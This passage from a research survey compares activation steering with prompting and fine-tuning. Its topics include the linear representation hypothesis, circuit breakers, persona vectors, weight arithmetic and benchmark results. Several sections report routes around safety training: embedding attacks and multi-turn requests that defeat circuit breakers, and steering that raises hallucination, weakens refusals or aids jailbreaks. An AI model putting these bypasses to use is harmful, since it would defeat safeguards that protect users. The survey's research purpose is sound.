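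On this evidence, steering mostly changes what the model's components output and has little effect on which parts of the text they draw on. This is more consistent with a constant push than with a change in how the model processes a request, although the MLPs in later layers still handle the push differently depending on context. The study covers one behaviour, and its circuits come from cases where steering changed the answer. It also traces the path of an added vector, which may not be the path that determines whether an unsteered model refuses.

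### One direction with four effects

The case for steering began from the premise that models represent traits as directions in activation space, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. One version, from Chris Olah of Anthropic, holds that concepts combine by addition, so a model represents informal feedback as the sum of its vectors for "informal" and "feedback". It also holds that a longer vector means more of the same concept, or more confidence that the concept is present.

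*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each part. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. The steering strength alone determines which task the model performs. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

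Such results are possible because a transformer's layers aren't linear. Suppose some neurons together compute

$$r(s-1) - 2\,r(s-2) + r(s-3)$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the steering vector, and $r$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is 0 up to strength 1, rises to 1 at strength 2, and is 0 again from strength 3 onwards. A behaviour that depends on these neurons appears at strength 2 and disappears at strength 4, where other neurons could produce a different behaviour. Combining vectors can also have unexpected effects. A neuron that computes $r(s_1 + s_2 - 1.5)$ outputs 0 when only one of the two vectors is applied at strength 1, but 0.5 when both are applied at that strength.

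A steering experiment supports only the claim that adding a given vector at a given strength causes the observed behaviour in the situations tested. Successful steering is not enough to identify the direction with a concept, because by that standard Hewitt's single direction would be four concepts at once.

Hewitt's vectors could be called artificial, because gradient descent searched for directions with these odd properties, whereas a mean difference comes from simple arithmetic on examples. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in such a high-dimensional space is also unnatural, that trained vectors steer better than mean differences, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" formally. This is a good answer if the question is whether the hypothesis holds in general. The objection still matters to someone who already uses a mean-difference vector, because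 the experiments show that such directions exist but not that they are common.

Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. Calculus offers one explanation for why they can work without directions being concepts. For a small strength $\alpha$, the model's output $f$ satisfies

$$f(h + \alpha v) \approx f(h) + \alpha J v$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $h$. Doubling a small $\alpha$ then doubles the effect, and adding two small vectors adds their effects, whatever the vectors represent. At larger strengths the approximation can fail, and useful strengths are often large.

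Contrast data still evidently yields many directions that have useful effects at the strengths tested. Li and colleagues' mean difference raised truthfulness far more than a random direction did, and Beaglehole and colleagues steered models with hundreds of concept vectors. But a developer needs to test each strength and each combination, because doubling the strength may not give more of the same trait, and adding an honesty vector to a brevity vector may not give short, honest answers.

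Other work casts doubt on the idea that each steering vector matches one concept. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used a sparse autoencoder to break steering vectors for 950 concepts into features. The vectors came from four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Some of these failures could come from the autoencoder or its feature labels, so the result doesn't prove that the vectors lack the concepts.

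A steering vector computed as a mean difference may also combine several concepts, some of which the researcher may not want. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each activation from one dataset with the most similar activation from a contrasting dataset, then trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder split mean-difference vectors into components with distinguishable effects, and removing selected components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes a different geometry, in which a vector's effect on an activation partly depends on the activation's position around a central axis.

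### What a model reports and what it does

Even if a vector reliably makes a model describe itself as cautious, the model may not act cautiously. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two psychology games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon and decides how far to pursue a reward at the risk of losing it. They measured self-report with the BFI-44, a general personality questionnaire, and DOSPERT, which asks directly about risky activities.

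The researchers made vectors in nine ways, grouped into four families. Some vectors came from instructions to take or avoid risk in one of the games, and others from the model's own choices in a game. The rest came from descriptions of a risk-taking person or from broad personality profiles that never mention risk. The researchers applied each vector at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires, which they ran in separate contexts so that one could not influence the other.

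The table gives each family's median effect, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted a result as real only if it exceeded 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
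| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of personal description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of 40 tests of behaviour. Vectors from the model's own choices showed the reverse pattern, with an effect in all 16 tests of behaviour. Raising the steering strength didn't make either type of vector affect both self-report and behaviour.

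Only the vectors from game instructions affected both, but their effect on behaviour came largely from surface cues. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible pairs risk with large quantities, so its vector could simply make the model prefer larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such cues, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for vectors from the model's own choices.

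The directions that changed behaviour and those that changed self-report were close to perpendicular. Removing one group's directions from the other's vectors left 92% to 102% of their effect. Combining a vector from each group moved behaviour and self-report the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report vector in the combination made models report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

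The vectors that change behaviour seem to represent a way of playing a particular game rather than the model's true attitude to risk, since those built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. Human risk-taking also varies between areas of life, so a language model may not have a single disposition towards risk either. The games are also simple, and the researchers measured the probabilities of the model's answers, not its behaviour in a long task.

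Still, the risk-taking study gives a reason not to infer a change in behaviour from a higher score on Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility test. The test used multiple-choice questions about what the model would accept or do, so a higher score is closer to a change in self-report than to a change in behaviour.

### Circuit breakers

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, argues that single-vector methods may soon fail even while the vector is being applied, because its author expects capable models to resist them much as people decline to act on intrusive thoughts. That is an intuition, and Beaglehole and colleagues' finding that newer and larger models were easier to steer suggests the opposite. A more certain problem is that a steering vector's effect ends when the operator removes it. A developer can write a constant vector into the model's bias terms, but the model then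 adds the same vector on every input. Several methods instead use representations to decide how to change the weights.

Circuit breakers are an early example. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), to stop a model's harmful answers by disrupting the internal states that produce them. The researchers train small LoRA matrices on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals that the model should keep. The loss is

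$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_s, h_s^{\mathrm{orig}})\big) + c_r \big\| h_r - h_r^{\mathrm{orig}} \big\|$$

Here $h_s$ is an activation on harmful text, $h_r$ is one on text to preserve, and "orig" marks values from the original model. The weight $c_s$ falls during training while $c_r$ rises, so training puts more emphasis on disruption at first and on preservation later.

Suppose the original activation on a harmful answer was (2, 0, −1). If training moves it to (1, 3, 2), their dot product is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, so the first term of the loss is zero. The loss doesn't specify where the activation should go, so the model may refuse or produce nonsense.

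Circuit breaking avoids the weakness that Lyu and colleagues identified in ordinary refusal training. The gradient of a next-token loss shrinks when words are predictable. The circuit-breaker loss compares activations, so predictable words don't shrink its gradient in this way. Zou and colleagues reported that their two main models complied with harmful requests about 90% less often under a range of attacks, with little drop in general benchmark scores.

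Later tests were less favourable. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler reported that stronger attacks on the vectors a model computes for its input tokens always succeeded. These attacks require access to the model's weights. Other researchers found that people often got past the defence by spreading a harmful request over several messages. Training had made the original harmful states harder to reach, but the models could still produce harmful text through other states.

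### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Fine-tuning can give a model traits that its developers don't want. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues computed vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that encouraged these traits or contained mistakes in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a persona vector, the more the model tended to show that trait afterwards, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.97.

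Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait from the fine-tuned model reduced the trait, but large subtractions also lowered MMLU scores. Chen and colleagues therefore tried preventative steering, in which they *added* the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. These models showed less of the trait than models fine-tuned without the vector, and kept more of their general ability than models steered after fine-tuning.

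A toy calculation explains why this can work. Suppose the training data fit best when the activation's component along the trait vector is $T$. The model's weights supply an amount $w$ of this component and the researcher adds an amount $a$, so a simple loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + a - T)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = w + a - T$$

Training stops when $w = T - a$, where $T$ is the shift toward the trait that fits the data, $a$ is the shift the researcher adds with the vector, and $w$ is the shift the weights learn. If $T = 2$ and the researcher adds nothing, the weights learn a shift of 2 and the trait stays in the model. If the researcher adds 2, the model already fits the data, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change in that direction. When the researcher removes the vector, the trait component returns to zero. If the researcher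 adds 3, the weights learn a shift of −1, which leaves the model with less of the trait than it had before training.

Real models can learn a trait in more ways than by changing this one number. Training can strengthen the trait in other layers, or along directions that the persona vector misses. Chen and colleagues found that steering at several layers sometimes worked better than steering at one. The calculation also suggests that if the vector overlaps with something the data should teach, such as a confident tone, the model will learn less of that too.

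Concept ablation fine-tuning prevents the model from using an unwanted concept during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues describe it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They find candidate directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, and a person decides which ones represent concepts that the model shouldn't rely on. During fine-tuning, they remove the activation's component along each chosen direction $u$:

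$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, u \rangle u$$

The removed component no longer affects the loss, so the gradient that reaches the earlier layers has no component along $u$. For example, if $u$ is (1, 0, 0) and the gradient would otherwise have been (3, 1, 0), the earlier layers receive (0, 1, 0). The model has to fit the data in some other way, and after training it runs without the ablation.

Their main test was emergent misalignment in models trained only to write insecure code. Concept ablation reduced misaligned answers by a factor of ten without worsening performance on the coding task. They needed no examples of good behaviour outside the training task, but someone had to recognise the unwanted concepts in advance. Later layers could also rebuild an ablated concept from related information, so success depends on finding enough of the relevant directions.

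### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

A developer can also look for a direction in the weights themselves. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune one copy of a model on a small dataset that shows a behaviour and another copy on data that shows the opposite. If the starting weights are $\theta_0$ and the two copies end at $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$, the steered model has weights

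$$\theta' = \theta + k\big[(\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0)\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the model to be changed and $k$ is the strength. The starting weights cancel, which leaves $\theta_+ - \theta_-$.

The subtraction removes what the two fine-tunes have in common, as contrast pairs do for a steering vector. For example, the model might learn to write short answers about politics from both datasets, but to flatter the user from only one. If the two fine-tunes change a pair of weights by (2, 5) and (−1, 5), the difference is (3, 0), and the shared change of 5 cancels. In practice, the cancellation will be less exact, because the model can learn the shared features slightly differently in each run.

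Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment, and they report that it often generalises further than activation steering. They also offer preliminary evidence that researchers can detect worrying traits as they emerge in training by checking whether the training run moves the weights in the direction of the trait, without having to find inputs on which the model behaves badly.

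The method falls between steering and training, which are usually treated as opposing approaches. Its strength can be adjusted, as in steering, but it learns from demonstrations and produces an ordinary set of weights. It takes more work than computing a mean difference because it requires two training runs.

### Weight edits that act as steering vectors

Some weight edits are exactly equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the input, as a recent case shows. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, a programming environment in which it could read and change the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million parameters. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the work, the small model tended to repeat itself when answering mathematics questions. In a first test, 85 of 96 answers reached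 the 32,768-token limit.

Astra traced the loops to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 wrote into the residual stream, and weakened that direction. The edit changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, without gradient descent.

| Score (%) | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |

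To see why such an edit amounts to steering, recall that an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' value vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by an activation $a_i(x)$ that depends on the input. Let $u$ be the repetition direction, with length 1. One way to weaken it is to choose a set $S$ of neurons and replace each of their value vectors with $v_i - c\langle v_i, u\rangle u$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. The MLP's output then becomes

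$$\mathrm{MLP}'(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) + \alpha(x)\,u, \qquad \alpha(x) = -c \sum_{i \in S} a_i(x)\,\langle v_i, u \rangle$$

This is the steering formula with vector $u$ and strength $\alpha(x)$. The strength is zero when the chosen neurons are inactive and grows with the amount of $u$ they write.

As an example, let $u$ be (1, 0, 0), let $c$ be 0.8, and suppose the chosen neurons produce the whole output. On looping text, the MLP writes (3, 1, 0), and the edit changes this to (0.6, 1, 0), a shift of −2.4 along $u$. On other text, the MLP writes (0.1, 1, 2), and the edit shifts it by only −0.08. A fixed steering vector strong enough to stop the loops would also have shifted the second output by −2.4.

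The same reasoning applies to any change $\Delta W$ to a matrix that writes into the residual stream. If the matrix's input is $a(x)$, the edit adds $\Delta W a(x)$ to the stream. When $\Delta W$ has rank one, it equals $u b^\top$ for some vectors $u$ and $b$, so the edit adds the direction $u$ with strength $\langle b, a(x)\rangle$. The single gradient step derived earlier for preference training has this form. A change of higher rank adds several directions, each with its own strength. A bias term is the special case in which the strength is the same for every input.

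The equivalence holds for one layer and a given input. In Qwen, the edit at layer 15 also changed the input to layer 19, so the two shifts interact. Edits to the query and key matrices change how much tokens attend to one another instead of adding a direction to the stream.

Steering that depends on the input can also imitate fine-tuning. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) used an idealised form of steering to test where in a layer an intervention can do the most. The best place was the layer's output, where the MLP's contribution has already joined the residual stream and the intervention can draw on both. Sprocket Lab then added a small trained adapter there, with a nonlinear step to capture some effects of fine-tuning that a linear adapter would miss.

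Knowing whether an intervention changes weights or activations therefore tells us little about how deep it goes. Astra's edit changed the computation that produced the loops and will last as long as the weights do, but it probably taught the model no mathematics. The share of mathematics answers that ran out of space fell from 93% to 33.1%, which let the model finish work it could already do. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops, and that model's MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

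Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably make such edits only because its training included earlier experiments of the same kind by humans (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*). The models it repaired were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, and repetition is easy to observe and measure. A direction for honesty would be much harder to find and check, because a developer would first have to establish that it affects what the model does, not just how it describes itself.

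## How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning in strength and side effects

A shallow change can still be useful if it is strong and does little damage elsewhere. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that apply several methods to the same task. Most compare steering with prompts and supervised fine-tuning, and only a few include preference optimisation. Experiments that leave it out can't show how steering compares with it, because a steering vector that does worse than a prompt might still do better than DPO.

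### The AxBench ranking

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built the benchmark that the RePS experiments later used. In each test, the model has to follow an everyday instruction while bringing in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The overall score is the harmonic mean of a language-model judge's ratings for the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), each from 0 to 2:

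$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that leaves out the bridge or ignores the question scores 0, however good it is otherwise. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5.

The researchers used 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each steering method and concept, they tried 14 strengths on half of the test instructions, then scored the best one on the other half. They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

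| Method | Average steering score | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (a trained low-rank edit to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full supervised fine-tuning* | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
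| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained on demonstrations | 0.026 | 0.912 |

The asterisk marks a method that the researchers ran only on Gemma 2 2B and only for 20 concepts.

Prompting scored highest, but its lead depended on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, LoReFT scored about the same as prompting. In the 9B model, prompting rose to about 1.07 and LoReFT to only about 0.77. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which helps prompting more than steering with a vector.

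The mean difference and the linear probe were among the best methods for detection but among the weaker ones for steering. This fits the earlier finding in LLaMA-7B that steering along the direction a probe had learned for telling true answers from false ones did little to make the model truthful.

The ranking depends partly on Wu and colleagues' decision to count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. If LoReFT counts as steering, the best steering method beats both kinds of weight fine-tuning. The score in the last row also depends heavily on how the researchers trained the vector. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, their vector trained on demonstrations scored 0.072, whereas a vector trained for the same purpose in the RePS study scored 0.663.

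Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoder features come close to LoRA's score on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. The low original score for autoencoders was therefore partly due to poor feature labels, a possibility that the AxBench paper raised. But LoRA scored well below prompting, so prompting still ranks first.

### Side effects on knowledge, reasoning and safety

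AxBench measures only two side effects, loss of relevance and loss of fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built SteerScope, a broader suite that also covers knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. They tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models, applying single-layer methods at layer 20. For each method with an adjustable strength, they plotted the presence of the concept against the average of eleven side effects.

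In both models, no activation steering method had a stronger effect than a prompt without also having larger side effects. Effects and side effects generally both grew as the steering strength increased. Methods that learn their intervention by gradient descent did better than those that compute it directly, such as by taking a mean difference.

The next table gives part of their results for Gemma 2 2B, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All three measures of change are on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt.

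| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 | 57% |
| Mean difference | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 46% |

A-PSR had a 37% stronger effect on the concept than the prompt did, but it reduced relevance more than four times as much. The mean difference had a third of the prompt's effect and reduced both relevance and fluency more. In languages other than English, most methods kept their effect on the concept but produced less relevant and less fluent answers, so testing only in English would miss much of the decline.

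A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt but larger side effects, so the result doesn't show that steering is worse overall. A developer who needs more of the concept than a prompt can produce might accept the larger side effects. The average also weights every side effect equally, whereas truthfulness would probably matter more than fluency in a medical service. At low strengths, some vectors even improved abilities they weren't meant to affect. Reversing these vectors removed or reversed the improvement, so it came from what they represent and not just from a small disturbance to the model.

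Prompting also benefits from the choice of models. Both Gemma models were already instruction-tuned, and Yang and colleagues suggest that prompts do well because they draw on this ability to follow instructions. Prompting's performance therefore depends partly on post-training. SteerScope includes RePS, which uses a preference loss to train a steering intervention, but no model fine-tuned with DPO.

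### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte noted that a prompt also changes activations. To measure the change, they ran a model on an answer it had written under an instruction such as "be sycophantic", once with the instruction and once without, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes activations by the same amount at every token.

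Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), lets the activation at each token set the strength:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, r\big(\langle h, w \rangle + b\big)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and $r$ again turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets $z$, $w$ and $b$. If $w$ is (1, 0, 0), $b$ is −0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1, a token with activation (1, 1, 1) receives half of $z$, and a token with activation (0, 1, 1) receives none.

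The version that did best on personas and AxBench is trained to minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produces. A-PSR does this at every layer. The researchers discard training examples in which the prompt failed or produced incoherent text, so the method learns only from examples where the prompt worked and could outperform the prompt it imitates.

On AxBench, A-PSR scored 0.871 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075. In another test, three models were steered towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. The methods were compared at the same level of coherence, so that none could score higher by producing less coherent text.

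| Persona score at the prompt's coherence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

A-PSR beat the prompt in all three models, although its lead was large only in Qwen. Constant vectors trained at every layer did nearly as well. Varying the strength by token helped much more at a single layer than at every layer, so it doesn't fully explain A-PSR's success.

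Results were weaker for instructions about format, such as writing in capitals or dividing an answer into three sections. A version of A-PSR trained to reproduce the prompt's answers beat prompting in only one of four models. Some of these instructions contain a number, and a single direction with one strength can't represent every number. Without those instructions, A-PSR beat prompting in three of the four models. Adding steering to the prompt worked better than either method alone. In Mistral 7B, one-layer PSR and the prompt together followed 85.5% of instructions, compared with 61.8% for the prompt alone, while coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

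These results are compatible with SteerScope's, and the disagreement is mainly about which side effects to count. Both studies found that A-PSR introduces the concept more strongly than a prompt does. AxBench combines that gain with relevance and fluency in one score, and A-PSR scores higher than prompting. SteerScope also measures harm to knowledge, reasoning and safety, and tests whether a method can have a stronger effect without increasing overall side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte themselves found that A-PSR made Gemma 2 2B's answers noticeably less relevant.

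PSR also needs a prompt that works, because it imitates the prompt's effect. It can strengthen or adjust behaviour that a developer can already elicit by prompting, but it can't test whether steering reaches behaviour that no prompt can produce.

### Traits and roles across 50 behaviours

Which method works best also depends on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. They added a mean-difference vector at layer 15 and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 100.

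| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The paper concludes that steering can amplify dispositions but struggles to inject knowledge. The claim about dispositions fits the scores, but Llama evidently already had the knowledge, because it impersonated public figures well when a prompt named them. The vector failed to retrieve that knowledge. The attention layers can use a name in the prompt at every step to retrieve the facts a question needs. A fixed vector adds the same thing whether the question is about Marie Curie's research or her childhood.

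Steering's small leads on personality and misalignment came with much less relevant and coherent answers. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering and 78.6 or more with prompting, while coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Bas and Novak calculated these averages over all their trials. If those trials include every strength they tried, from 1 to 20, the averages overstate how much a well-chosen strength harms relevance and coherence. The persona score peaked at low to moderate strengths, and stronger steering eventually worsened both the persona and the answer.

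Some results concern misuse more than performance. Steering raised the hallucination score by over 60 points compared with prompting, possibly because a vector bypasses some of the resistance to inventing facts that a chat model learns in post-training. Clark's adapter also did better than prompts on instructions that a safety-trained model would resist.

### Comparisons that include DPO

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and steering as ways to weaken one value at a time, such as security or achievement. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten values. For supervised fine-tuning, they asked a model to rate how much each statement motivated it, then trained it to give the lowest rating to statements of the target value and its original ratings to the rest. For DPO, they paired each statement with its opposite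 and marked the opposite as preferred when the statement expressed the target value. For steering, they averaged the difference in activations between the two statements in each pair to get the steering vector.

They then tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, the writer has just paid off debts and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. Each post has three possible verdicts. The score is the sum of the changes in their probabilities, weighted +1 for the verdict that should become more likely, −1 for the one that should become less likely and 0.5 for the third. Moving 10 percentage points from the second verdict to the first therefore scores 20.

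| Average shift in the intended direction | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |
| DPO | 1.13 | −3.59 | 0.29 |
| Steering attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Steering the residual stream | −0.75 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly worked best in all three models. Steering attention outputs beat DPO in two of them, but neither method had much effect. The text used for supervised fine-tuning trained the models to give a short verdict on a statement, which resembles the forum test. The text used for DPO trained them to prefer one description to another, so DPO's low scores may reflect the training format as much as the loss.

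When Nie and colleagues reworded the statements about universalism to describe restraint instead of action, Qwen's score after supervised fine-tuning fell from 14.55 to −11.76. That 26-point drop is larger than the gap between supervised fine-tuning and DPO in the table. They tested general abilities only for supervised fine-tuning, which lowered MMLU scores by 1 to 2 points, so their results don't show how the side effects of DPO compare with those of steering.

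The second comparison, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* by Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), covers emotions and personality traits in four models. The table shows runs they selected as representative for emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. In open-ended tasks, the model described feelings, recalled invented memories or completed ambiguous stories, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion. In the self-report test, the model chose its current emotion from a list.

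| Method | Training data | Right emotion in open-ended text | Right emotion in self-report | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | EmoVignette | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Mean difference, two middle layers | GoEmotions | 74.6% | 98.6% | 3.8 |
| Strong probe vector, all layers | EmoTranslate | 92.4% | 33.8% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | EmoTranslate | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.3 |
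| DPO | CARER | 57.8% | 34.0% | 3.8 |

Prompting had the best balance of effect and quality. Strong steering at every layer produced more emotion in open-ended text, but the text was barely coherent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that DPO did worst on most emotion tasks and was unstable in training. The figures in this table don't isolate the effect of the DPO loss, because DPO was trained on a different dataset from the other methods and for far fewer steps than supervised fine-tuning (128 compared with 2,048).

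The ranking changed for personality. DPO and supervised fine-tuning did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire about extraversion, but less well on tests of the model's responses to situations and its writing style. On those two tests, steering at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt. A questionnaire alone would have overstated the effects of the weight-training methods, and of some of the risk-taking vectors in the previous section.

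Some side effects came from the emotion rather than the method, so choosing a gentler method would not remove them. Inducing joy in Llama, with either a steering vector or a prompt, made it refuse fewer harmful requests and made jailbreaks succeed more often. Steering towards anger made the model's language more toxic but also made it slightly better at protecting private information.

Together, the two studies give some evidence that DPO on a small, narrow dataset is a poor way to adjust a value or an emotion. They don't test DPO on a broad mixture of requests to make a model more helpful, which is the use that matters most to developers. No experiment here compares one copy of a model given broad preference training with another given only steering, which would be needed to show that steering can replace the preference stage.

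### Inputs on which steering does nothing or backfires

A steering vector can work on average and still do nothing, or have the opposite effect, on many inputs. Suppose a vector raises the probability of an honest answer by 0.3 on 70% of questions and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30%. The average gain is 0.15, which would look like a modest success if it were reported alone.

According to Bas and Novak's summary, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of variation is common. Many behaviours didn't respond to contrastive activation addition at any layer or strength, and for some the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Tan and colleagues also found that accidental biases explained much of the variation between inputs. One such bias would be an imbalance between the answer letters in the contrast pairs, because a vector that partly means "choose A" helps when "A" is the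 honest option but does harm when the honest option is "B".

In the forum experiment, steering the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B had an average effect of only 0.96 because strong effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The shift was 7.28 in the intended direction for self-direction and 15.75 in the wrong direction for achievement.

Studies differ on whether the separation between positive and negative activations predicts how well a steering vector will work. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, cites 2025 work by Braun and colleagues that links cleaner separation to greater reliability. Bas and Novak found no such link across their 50 behaviours, where the correlation between the size of the separation and the steering score was −0.045. Both could be right, because groups of activations can be far apart on average and still overlap. Two groups whose means are 2 apart hardly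 overlap if each spreads by 0.1 around its mean, but overlap almost completely if each spreads by 5.

### Usable strengths under a capability budget

Raj asked how strongly a developer can steer before the damage becomes unacceptable. The study applied contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in both directions, which gives 56 cases. For each case, Raj first chose the layer with the largest effect on behaviour. The strength $\alpha$ was then the one with the largest gain that satisfied

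$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \geq -\varepsilon$$

Here $L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The three benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning). Raj then fixed each setting and tested it on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget.

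| Budget (percentage points) | Cases with any steering | Behaviour still changed | Stayed within budget | Both | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 56 | 43 or more | 43 or more | 43 | 76.8% |

The percentages understate the difference between the first two budgets because they leave out cases where the best permitted strength was zero. Of all 56 cases, steering was usable in 16% with a 1-point budget and 71% with a 3-point budget. The effect on behaviour usually carried over to new questions, so capability loss was the main obstacle at the 1-point budget.

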